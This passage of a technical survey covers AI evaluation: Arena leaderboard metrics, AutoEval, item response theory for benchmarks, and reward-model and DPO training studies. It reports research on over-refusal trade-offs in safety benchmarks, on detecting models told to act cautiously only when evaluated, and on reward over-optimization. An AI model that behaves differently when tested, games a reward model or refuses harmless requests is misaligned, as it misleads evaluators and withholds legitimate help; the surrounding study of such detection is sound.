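At launch, Arena used five measures of a result: whether the user marked the task as a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints, whether the agent followed corrections, how quickly it recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. The headline score was the average of the five, so Arena decided how much each quality mattered, a choice users make themselves when they vote.

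The design also loses an advantage of comparisons, where a user's severity cancels out because the same user judges both outputs. When each user sees only one agent, random assignment balances harsh and lenient users only on average, and only over many sessions. For success rates near 50%, a difference of two percentage points between two models needs about 4,800 sessions per model to be statistically significant. This is feasible, since Arena recorded 128,244 sessions in one week, although not every user marks the outcome.

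Random assignment keeps a comparison between models fair only if the comparison includes every session. Arena's original measure of corrections covered only sessions in which a user had corrected the agent, and some models need correcting more often than others. Suppose users correct model X in 10% of tasks and it fixes 60% of those mistakes, while they correct model Y in 40% of tasks and it fixes 80%. Y gets the better score, even though it leaves mistakes in 8% of tasks and X in only 4%. Arena changed the measure in September 2026 to give credit for getting things right the first time. In October it replaced the measure of recovery from failed commands, which had a similar fault, with the number of failures per command, and many models' scores shifted. However, an agent can lower its failure rate on the new measure by running many trivial commands.

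Arena is still revising this leaderboard and adding new categories. It introduced a new Agent Arena Index on November 18, 2026, and opened a leaderboard for 3D work six days later.

### AutoEval: scores before anyone has voted

In July 2026 Arena began publishing provisional scores for new models before people had voted on them. Arena trains a reward model on millions of past votes, then has the new model answer real prompts that other models have already answered. The reward model scores the new model's answer and another model's answer to the same prompt, and converts the difference into a probability, which counts as a fractional vote. The usual Bradley–Terry fit combines these votes with human votes on the other models. This takes less than an hour, and Arena updates the score once enough people have voted.

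To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored the models that came out later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval ranked the better one higher over 90% of the time, and beyond 15 points it always did. It is therefore a good way to shortlist models, but it can't settle which model is first when the top two are seven points apart.

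AutoEval supplies a prior rating for each new model. Glicko starts most new players at 1,500 because it has no information about them, whereas a reward model can score a new model's answers. If AutoEval scores were typically off by 10 points, each would carry about as much information as 1,200 human votes. A leaderboard could give the score that much weight at first, and its influence would shrink as human votes accumulated.

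More automatic votes would not reduce that error, because they all come from the same reward model. If it overrates a style, it does so in every battle. Arena lists changing tastes among the difficulties. A developer that trains on similar votes may produce the style that the reward model overrates.

### Why companies with more entries score higher

Singh and colleagues plotted each developer's best score against the number of models it had on Arena. Developers with more models and more battles tended to have higher best scores. Private testing could cause this by letting developers pick variants that scored well by luck, and access to prompts could cause it by helping them prepare. But wealthy companies also build better models and release more of them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that ability matters. A plot of public scores can't separate these explanations.

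Their trial with two identical entries came closer because it ruled out differences in quality, but two entries are too few to measure the effect precisely. A better test would compare each model's scores from votes before and after its release. Some movement is normal even for a model that had no rival variants, because voters and prompts change after a launch. If models chosen from many variants fell further than models that entered alone, the extra fall would estimate how much luck had raised their original scores. Outsiders can't run this test unless Arena releases the votes from before each launch.

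## Reanalysis of benchmark answers with item response theory

Outsiders can reanalyse benchmark results more easily than votes, because some leaderboards publish which questions each model got right. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard has such records for thousands of models. The Rasch model treats each correct answer as a win against the question and each wrong answer as a loss.

### Difficulty and discrimination

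The Rasch model assumes that all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally well. Real questions differ. If the answer key is wrong or the wording is ambiguous, a strong model may do no better than a weak one. The two-parameter model therefore gives each question a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty, b:

P(model answers correctly) = σ(a × (ability − b))

A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5.

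Suppose models X and Y answer the same four questions, all with a difficulty of zero. The first two questions have a discrimination (a) of 2, and the last two have an a of 0.5. X gets only the first two right, and Y only the last two. Both have an accuracy of 50%, and the Rasch model gives both an ability of zero. The two-parameter model weights each right answer in proportion to a, so its maximum likelihood estimates of ability are 0.86 for X and −0.86 for Y.

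Difficulty would not change which of the two comes first. When models answer the same questions, a right answer to a hard question earns no more credit than a right answer to an easy one with the same discrimination. Under the Rasch model, the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers, which the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* calls the sufficiency of sum scores. Difficulty matters when models answer different questions, because 50% on a hard set implies more ability than 50% on an easy one.

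### How informative a question is

The information that a question gives about a model's ability is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is highest when ability equals difficulty. At that point, a question with an a of 2 is worth four with an a of 1, as with judges' votes. But for a model two units away from the difficulty, it is less informative than just one of them (0.07 against 0.10), because the result is almost certain.

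If 100 questions match a model's ability in difficulty and have a discrimination (a) of 1, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.2. This equals the standard error of the rating difference between two equally strong models after 100 votes.

### Choosing questions for each model

Computerized school tests use this formula to pick each question according to the answers so far. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models during training, when developers repeatedly test saved checkpoints. They used the recorded answers of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question on six benchmarks. Then they gave each new checkpoint the most informative question for its estimated ability, updated the estimate, and repeated.

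They compared this with two simpler methods on checkpoints from six other models. Both choose questions at random, but one reports accuracy and the other reports an ability estimate from the two-parameter model. The rank error in the table measures how badly a result on one benchmark predicts a checkpoint's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation measures how much the score changes between successive checkpoints.

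| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 100 | Rank error, 500 | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 100 | Fluctuation, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Switching from accuracy to ability brought most of the improvement in rank error, and choosing questions adaptively brought most of the improvement in fluctuation at 100 questions or more. With 500 questions, the three rank errors were similar. Earlier critics had called IRT a "false promise" because it made scores fluctuate more. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for two earlier IRT methods, but found that adapting the questions to the model removed the problem.

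Adaptive testing also avoided faulty questions, because such questions tend to have low discrimination. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

Adaptive pairing stretched the scores of school essays because the same lucky results determined both the scores and the later pairs. This is less of a risk here because the questions' parameters come from other models' records and stay fixed during the test. But luck can still affect which questions look discriminating. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split their models into two halves and estimated the questions' discriminations separately in each. On the AdvBench benchmark, the 25 most discriminating questions in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Using a prior on the questions' parameters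 raised this to 68%.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the answers of 192 language models to 5,067 usable questions from eight safety benchmarks. A "correct" answer is one that earns credit on the benchmark, such as refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one that looks harmful. They estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark, then looked for a few underlying factors that could explain the differences between models.

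One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless ones. Most of the eight benchmarks reward refusals, so a model could raise its average by refusing more requests, harmful or not. The number of factors is less certain than the trade-off, because one version of a standard test supported only two factors.

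Adaptive tests worked well when they were short, but they soon lost their advantage as they got longer. On three benchmarks, ten adaptive questions estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For an average of all eight, random selection needed about 55 questions to match 25 adaptive ones. An evaluator who can use a few hundred questions therefore gains little accuracy from choosing them adaptively.

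The fitted model can also reveal suspicious answers. If an AI model fails easy questions but passes hard ones, its pattern of answers is improbable even if its total score looks normal. Test designers use such patterns to look for cheating. To test this on AI, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied only to some questions, the check caught 90–97% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When it applied to every question, the check caught only 35%, because the model then looked like one that is always cautious. Comparing the model's new ability estimate with its earlier one caught 84% of those cases. A model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch than one that follows a simple instruction.

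### Finding faulty questions

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, using 114 models and 20,986 questions. They added a floor, c, and a ceiling, d, to the two-parameter model:

P(model's answer matches the key) = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (ability − b))

They fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0. With a ceiling of 0, a model becomes less likely to match the answer key as its ability rises. If this version fits better, the key is probably wrong. The next table shows how many of each method's 200 most suspicious questions were mislabelled.

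| Method | Mislabelled among the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Comparison of the two ceilings | 95% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten best models | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on known errors | 90% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 73.5% |
| Lowest discrimination in the two-parameter model | 72.5% |

Checking whether the ten best models disagree with the answer key works nearly as well as the more elaborate method. The test also favours methods of this kind, because Land and Bikel decided which questions were mislabelled by having GPT-5.4 combine the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, both the method and the test will count a correct key as wrong. The results are therefore best used as a list of questions for people to check.

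Some of the errors are obvious. In one pair of answers about business etiquette in Japan, the preferred answer stated that women are expected to lead meetings. In another pair, both answers gave the correct angle in a triangle, so neither should have been preferred.

Four of the seven benchmarks contain preferences instead of factual questions, so the method also works on comparisons. It flagged one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, whose answers matched 78% of the apparently wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the test data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but we can't tell which from the answers alone.

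### When a model answers everything correctly

A perfect score has no finite maximum-likelihood ability, just as an unbeaten team has no finite rating. Adding a prior makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends on the length of the test. Suppose every question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination (a) of 1, and the prior on ability is a standard normal distribution. A model that gets all 10 questions right has an estimated ability of 1.6. If it gets all 100 right, the estimate is 3.4. Neither test shows how much harder the questions would have to be before the model started to fail.

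Questions can cause the same problem. If no model answers a question correctly, its estimated difficulty is infinite, so analysts usually drop it. If every model above some ability gets a question right and every model below gets it wrong, its estimated discrimination is infinite. This is more likely when there are few models. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) found that a standard package failed to converge on four of six large benchmarks, even with 2,211 models. They attributed the failures to badly conditioned data and proposed a more stable procedure.

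Adaptive testing also fails at the top of the scale. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones soon reaches questions that none of them solved, and the earlier models' answers can't show which of these are hardest. Measuring the new model then requires refitting the difficulties with answers from newer models or writing harder questions.

### Linking old and new benchmarks

Once models score near 100%, developers move to a harder benchmark, so old and new models often have no benchmark in common. AI researchers can link the two benchmarks through models tested on both, whereas exam designers link tests by repeating questions.

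The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It developed the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI compares AI models to chess players and benchmarks to chess puzzles, which can also have Elo ratings. The formula is the two-parameter one, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

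expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. Its log-odds are 2 and −1, so the new benchmark is 30 points harder. If an older model scores 50% on the old benchmark and a newer model scores 73% on the new one, the newer model is 40 points ahead, although these two models have no benchmark in common.

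The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. How much a 24-point lead over GPT-5 raises a model's score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. If GPT-5 scores 50% on a benchmark, a model at 174 should score 87% with a slope of 0.08 and 99% with a slope of 0.21.

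Epoch AI fits capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a 90% interval for each model. It treats a perfect score as 99.9% to keep the fit finite. It also excludes any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that answered everything correctly would get no index value. Leaving such a model out seems better than publishing a number that depends mainly on the prior.

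A refit can shift the values of old models slightly even if nobody has tested them again. The accuracy of a link also depends on the models that took both tests, and errors add up along a chain of links, as they do between generations of models on Arena. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can make their models look more capable than they are by optimizing for particular benchmarks. If developers have optimized newer models for the benchmarks that link them to older ones, the index will overstate progress. The index leaves out Arena-style ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

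A high index value also doesn't guarantee good work outside the benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Few models, many of them related

School tests may have thousands of pupils, but IRT studies of AI often have only one or two hundred models. Even if 100 models all have abilities close to a question's difficulty, the estimate of that difficulty still has a standard error of about 0.2, and discriminations are harder to estimate. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking one model the same question many times reduces the noise in its answers but does not add another test-taker.

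The models are also related. Of the 192 models in the safety study, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Related models are likely to make the same mistakes, but the usual standard errors assume that models are independent. If models came in families of ten and answers within a family had an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7, so 192 models would provide about as much information as 52 independent ones.

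Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing models so that no two models' answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more. Takayama and Shimizu propose getting more information from each model by using the probability it assigned to the correct option. A model that gave the right answer a 95% chance gets more credit than one that gave it 40%, even if both chose it. In their simulations, adding models improved the estimates for questions more when they used these probabilities than when they only marked answers right or wrong. But some companies don't reveal these probabilities, and there is no single probability to use for a model that reasons at length before answering.

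### Translated questions

Many non-English benchmarks are translations from English. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether questions keep their difficulty and discrimination when translated. They ran about 100 models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and on a multilingual version of MMLU in seven.

After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the MMLU questions still differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The shifts were largest in Swahili and Telugu. Discrimination was even less consistent across languages. On a scale where 1 means the questions rank in the same order in every language, agreement for the mathematics questions was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination.

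A study by Dhar and colleagues weakens the case for the two-parameter model when a test has to work in several languages. They used the answers in one language to choose the most informative half of the MMLU questions, then checked how well models' scores on that half predicted their ranking in another language. The rank correlation was 0.88 with the Rasch model and 0.78 with the two-parameter model. Choosing questions by the models' average accuracy, without IRT, also gave 0.88. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may differ for the strongest ones.

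### Questions that favour particular models

The two-parameter model assumes that an AI model with higher ability is more likely to answer every question correctly. This doesn't hold for the safety benchmarks, since stricter AI models do better on some and worse on others. One remedy is to report several abilities for each AI model, but a more complex statistical model doesn't always help. Hofmann and colleagues found that giving each AI model several abilities, or a single ability across all six benchmarks, worked less well than giving it one ability per benchmark.

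Models with similar accuracy on a benchmark can also get different questions right. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. On one task, the model BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, while the model Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their accuracies were 49% and 51%, the same as a model would get by always answering "Yes" or always answering "No", respectively.

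To describe such differences, Luo and colleagues place models and questions on a map and subtract the distance between them from the Rasch formula:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty − distance

They then added a term for each model's tendency to do better on questions with a particular correct answer. Two models, one based on Phi-3 and one on DeepSeek-R1, differed by only 14 correct answers. Removing this tendency from the scores dropped the first from 396th place to 814th and raised the second from 344th to 97th. The median model moved by 61 places.

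The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate test with 17 models, Luo and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers both by the option's letter and by its full text. Adjusting for preferences among letters lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88. The map is more useful for finding out why two models differ than for correcting a ranking.

### The difficulty of prompts in comparisons

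A prompt's difficulty cancels out when two models answer it, but it still affects how often the comparison can separate them. Suppose model A has an ability of 4, model B has 3, and voters choose a correct answer over a wrong one but pick at random if both are right or both are wrong.

| Difficulty of the prompt | Exactly one model is right | A's share of votes | A's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
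| 0 | 6% | 51% | 10 Elo points |
| 3.5 | 53% | 62% | 87 Elo points |

When exactly one model is right, the odds that it is A are 2.7 to 1 in both rows, but the easy prompt produces far fewer such cases. If most users ask easy questions, strong models will seem almost equal on a leaderboard even when they differ greatly on hard questions.

An analyst can allow for this by giving each prompt a discrimination:

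log-odds that A wins = a(prompt) × (s(A) − s(B))

When an LLM judge compares every pair of 20 models on a fixed set of prompts, each prompt has 190 comparisons for estimating its discrimination, a. On Arena, almost every prompt is new, so the analyst would have to predict a from the prompt's text with a function shared by all prompts, much as a reward model predicts scores from the text of answers. Either way, a high a doesn't prove that a prompt tests quality. If the highest-rated models also write the longest answers, a prompt on which voters or the judge favor longer answers will get a high estimate of a.

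The right weight for hard prompts depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a model for difficult research needs to know about the 87-point gap. For someone who only asks easy questions, the two models are almost equally good, and giving more weight to hard prompts would exaggerate the difference.

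## Training experiments with reward models

A reward model influences how a new model will answer, whereas a benchmark or leaderboard only measures existing models. A developer who borrows a method from sport or school testing for one therefore needs to know whether it produces a better language model, as well as whether it fits the comparison data.

### Two measures of success

Researchers can evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of labelled pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher reward. They can also train a language model on that reward and measure the quality of the result, usually by having judges compare its answers with a baseline's. Measuring accuracy takes less work than this, and best-of-N sampling falls between the two. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one, without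 any further training of the language model.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good result, because optimization favors the answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly but gives a huge reward to any answer containing a meaningless phrase. If one answer in 100 contains the phrase, and those answers are of average quality, the phrase affects only about 2% of pairs and lowers accuracy to 74.5%. But the highest-scoring of 100 answers contains the phrase 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 500 contains it 99% of the time.

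Over-optimization occurs when training a language model against a reward model keeps raising its score but makes the outputs worse. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized language models against those. Scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while scores from the gold model rose, peaked and then fell.

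A similar gap appears with DPO. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often four open models of about 7 billion parameters gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher probability. The models did so for only 40–42% of pairs, partly because preferred answers tend to be longer and longer texts are less probable. Adjusting for length raised this to 53–54%. With perfect optimization at typical settings, three of the four would have reached about 97%. Early in training, this accuracy and the win rate against a baseline rose together, but they moved in opposite directions once the model was far from its reference model. A developer who used accuracy on pairs to decide when to stop training could therefore stop at the wrong time.

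### Bradley–Terry or an ordinary classifier

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) asked whether reward models need the Bradley–Terry formula. Picking the best of several answers requires ranking them correctly, but it doesn't require accurate win probabilities. Their alternative is to split up each pair and train a classifier to predict, from one answer alone, whether that answer won. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward.

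The experiments compared a classifier with Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. The new reward models were small networks or decision trees that took a numerical summary of each text as input. With best-of-500 sampling and five runs per setting, the classifier generally did better, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

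In sporting terms, the classifier predicts a win percentage, while Bradley–Terry produces a rating adjusted for the strength of opponents. The adjustment is essential when some teams have harder schedules than others. Here both answers in a pair come from the same language model and prompt, so schedules differ little, which may be why leaving out the adjustment did no harm.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

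Sun and colleagues also tried pairing answers to different prompts, which gave better results on both datasets than the usual pairs of answers to the same prompt. To find out why, they had the language model write ten answers to each prompt. Pairing across prompts helped a great deal when they used the two middle-ranked answers, where same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, but it made little difference when they used the best and worst answers. Two randomly chosen answers to one prompt were nearly as similar as the two middle-ranked ones.

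The longer version of the study, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), proves that for a broad class of distributions, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average than answers to the same prompt. Labellers therefore make fewer mistakes when comparing them.

There is another reason, which reverses a rule from sport. An even match says the most about the difference between two players' ratings. But a reward model has to learn how much each feature of a text matters, and two texts with nearly the same features say little about that. Suppose quality depends on one feature, whose true weight is 1. If two answers differ by x in that feature, the information that a comparison gives about the weight is

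x² × p × (1 − p), where p = σ(x)

This value is 0.06 when x is 0.5 and 0.20 when x is 1. It peaks at 0.44 when x is about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. A pairing rule that suits a chess league could therefore produce poor training pairs for a reward model.

An important limit of the experiment is that its labeller is simulated. It gives every answer a number, so it can easily compare a recipe with tax advice. People may find that much harder, or may simply pick the answer to the more interesting question. If people can compare answers across prompts, those comparisons would also determine the constant that comparisons within a prompt leave arbitrary in its rewards.

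### Ties and graded preferences

Developers often discard pairs of similar answers before using DPO. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (September 2024) tried keeping them by building the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas into DPO. They tested the modified versions on translation with a 7-billion-parameter model and on summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. For translation, each clear pair was the best and worst of 32 attempts according to an automatic measure, and each tied pair was the two attempts with the closest scores.

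Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data, with the slightly better answer labelled as the winner, made its results worse. Models trained on the same pairs with the tie formulas performed as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs and stayed closer to the reference model. They also became better at recognizing ties. With the Rao–Kupper formula and β at 0.1, accuracy at sorting new translation pairs into clear and tied ones rose from 60% to 73%, but the translations did not improve.

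A month later, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated that a Bradley–Terry fit understates differences in reward when labellers have to choose between answers they consider equal and do so at random. If labellers allowed to declare ties would do so for two-thirds of equally good pairs, a true difference of 2 is estimated as 1.3. The error never reverses a preference, so correcting it matters less for picking the best answer than for balancing the reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

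Correcting for this raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 53% to 60% in a model with 160 million parameters. The four published accuracies are all multiples of 1/240, so the test may have used as few as 240 pairs, which would give each accuracy a standard error of about three percentage points. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version beat ordinary DPO in 56% of decided comparisons according to one LLM judge and 54% according to another.

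Liu and colleagues also had language models label ties in an existing dataset. Their tie-aware DPO did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties grew, and clearly won when every training pair was a tie. But the gradient of the tie loss is zero at the start of training, when the model is identical to its reference, so a model trained only on ties should hardly change. This result suggests that forcing a choice between equal answers harms the model, but it isn't evidence that the model learns anything from ties.

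*Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a tie formula in a reward model for video, because the ordinary loss often gave tied videos sizeable differences in reward. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) handles graded labels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Its method learns thresholds that divide the difference in reward into seven bands, whereas earlier methods set a margin, a weight or a probability for each grade by hand. The learned thresholds need a ridge penalty, because without one the rewards can grow without limit.

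The next table compares the best version of their method with the best of three older methods in each case. The figures are percentages on two benchmarks of held-out pairs, for reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Base model and training data | RewardBench, thresholds | RewardBench, best older method | RM-Bench, thresholds | RM-Bench, best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 84.3 | 80.2 | 65.1 | 65.7 |
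| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 61.5 | 60.9 |

The thresholds score higher than the best of three alternatives in seven of the twelve comparisons, with an average lead of only 0.2 points. This is a harsh test, because each comparison uses whichever alternative scored highest. Against the hand-set margin alone, the average lead is 3.1 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench.

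Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranks a pair wrongly, the average difference in reward is 87% smaller than with ordinary Bradley–Terry. This would help in training, where errors with large reward differences do the most damage. But the ridge penalty on the thresholds may shrink all the rewards, including those for pairs the model ranks correctly. Dividing each model's errors by the typical size of its reward differences would make the comparison fairer.

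### Bounded and smoothed losses

IPO's squared loss gives each pair a finite target, which ordinary DPO lacks, but this has not clearly produced better language models. In 2024 Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen compared several preference-optimization methods in four settings with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, tuning each method separately. DPO beat IPO in all four settings on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM as the judge.

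Label smoothing also keeps the target finite, but it pulls preferences toward even odds when wrong labels have already done so. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed the opposite correction in 2024. If a known share ε of labels is wrong, their loss for each pair is

[(1 − ε) × loss on the label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this loss equals the loss that correct labels would give. In the paper's experiments, the method handled wrong labels better than ordinary DPO or smoothing. However, the loss on a single pair can now fall without limit, so the method no longer has a finite target.

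Comparisons between these losses are hard to interpret because β also changes the size of the training steps. Let h again be the change in the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to h is β/2 for DPO and 1/β for IPO. With β at 0.1, these are 0.05 and 10, so under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, IPO's first steps are 200 times as large as DPO's. Adaptive optimizers rescale the steps, which removes much of this difference.

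### Labelling noise and the strength of optimization

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that β causes trouble even within DPO. In theory,

β = strength of the penalty / noise in the labels

so a smaller β should let the model move further from its reference. Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with plain gradient descent and five random seeds. At the smallest β, 0.0005, the model hardly moved. Its distance from the reference was greatest when β was 0.002, at 0.83 per token, and fell to 0.54 when β was 0.01.

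The explanation is that training in effect stops once the push on h, which is β × σ(−βh), falls below some small value τ. Solving for h gives

h = (1/β) × ln(β/τ − 1)

If β is less than 2τ, the push is too weak from the start. The movement is largest when β is about 4.6τ and declines as β increases further. Kruzhilov therefore rescales the loss so that β no longer sets the step size, which leaves the best solution unchanged. The rescaled loss is also a better guide to progress. In ordinary DPO, runs with nearly identical loss curves can differ several-fold in their distance from the reference model.

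Picking the best of 500 answers moves a model by at most 5.2 per answer on the same scale, while a distance of 0.83 per token adds up to 166 over a 200-token answer. A reward model that works well in best-of-500 sampling could therefore still fail when training moves the language model much further.

### When DPO matches reward-based training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only if the reference model isn't too wrong to begin with. The condition is

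ln(reference probability of the better answer / that of the worse one) > −(difference in reward)/β

If 75% of people prefer the better answer and β is 0.1, the right-hand side is −11. The condition then fails if the reference model gives the worse answer more than 59,049 times the probability of the better one. This can easily happen when the better answer is longer, because 20 extra tokens with an average probability of one half each make it about a million times less likely.

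When the condition fails, the ideal RLHF model still gives the worse answer the higher probability, because the penalty outweighs the reward. DPO's loss can also fall while the model continues to rank the worse answer higher. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two methods then have different objectives. But Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same solution, whatever the reference model, if optimization is perfect and the true share of people who prefer each answer is known. The condition therefore seems to determine whether that shared solution matches people's preferences. The methods can still differ in practice, since DPO trains on only one label per pair and has no finite target.

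Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that favours the preferred answer outright, and report the best results on standard benchmarks. The constraint could have a drawback, because it overrides the penalty that keeps the model close to text for which the reward is reliable.

### Unreliable labellers and different tastes

Kruzhilov's formula suggests using a rater model in DPO to set β for each rater. A rater whose choices are twice as noisy should have half the β, just as a judge-aware ranking gives that rater half the discrimination. This requires a record of which rater labelled each pair. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that most datasets have a single rater per pair or publish only the combined preference, which makes individual raters hard to study.

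Sun and colleagues added artificial noise, varying the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, and the classifier's results fell less than Bradley–Terry's. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade, as a badly calibrated rater might. Even with every label shifted, accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same, because the learned thresholds moved too. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random also did little harm. Neither test covers labellers who share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

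When labellers want different things, one reward per answer can't represent all their preferences. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that an ordinary reward model trained on such labellers' choices in effect ranks answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate against the others. They trained a model to predict a range of rewards for each answer. On a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, the range was wide where the two goals conflicted. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

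### Uncertainty as protection against over-optimization

A range of rewards can also represent uncertainty about a single person's preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability distribution over rewards, much as Thurstone did for impressions, and proves that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this approach.

The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in a reward is to use an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same data. Suppose five models score one answer 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0, and another 6, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The second answer has the higher average, but the first ranks higher under a cautious rule that uses the lowest reward. TrueSkill's cautious scores rank players in much the same way.

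In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. In best-of-N sampling, cautious rules for combining their scores nearly eliminated over-optimization, whether or not 25% of the labels were wrong, and improved the gold reward by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the same rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the reference model prevented it. These results are stronger evidence than a gain in accuracy on pairs because they measure over-optimization directly, and preventing it is the purpose of the uncertainty estimates.

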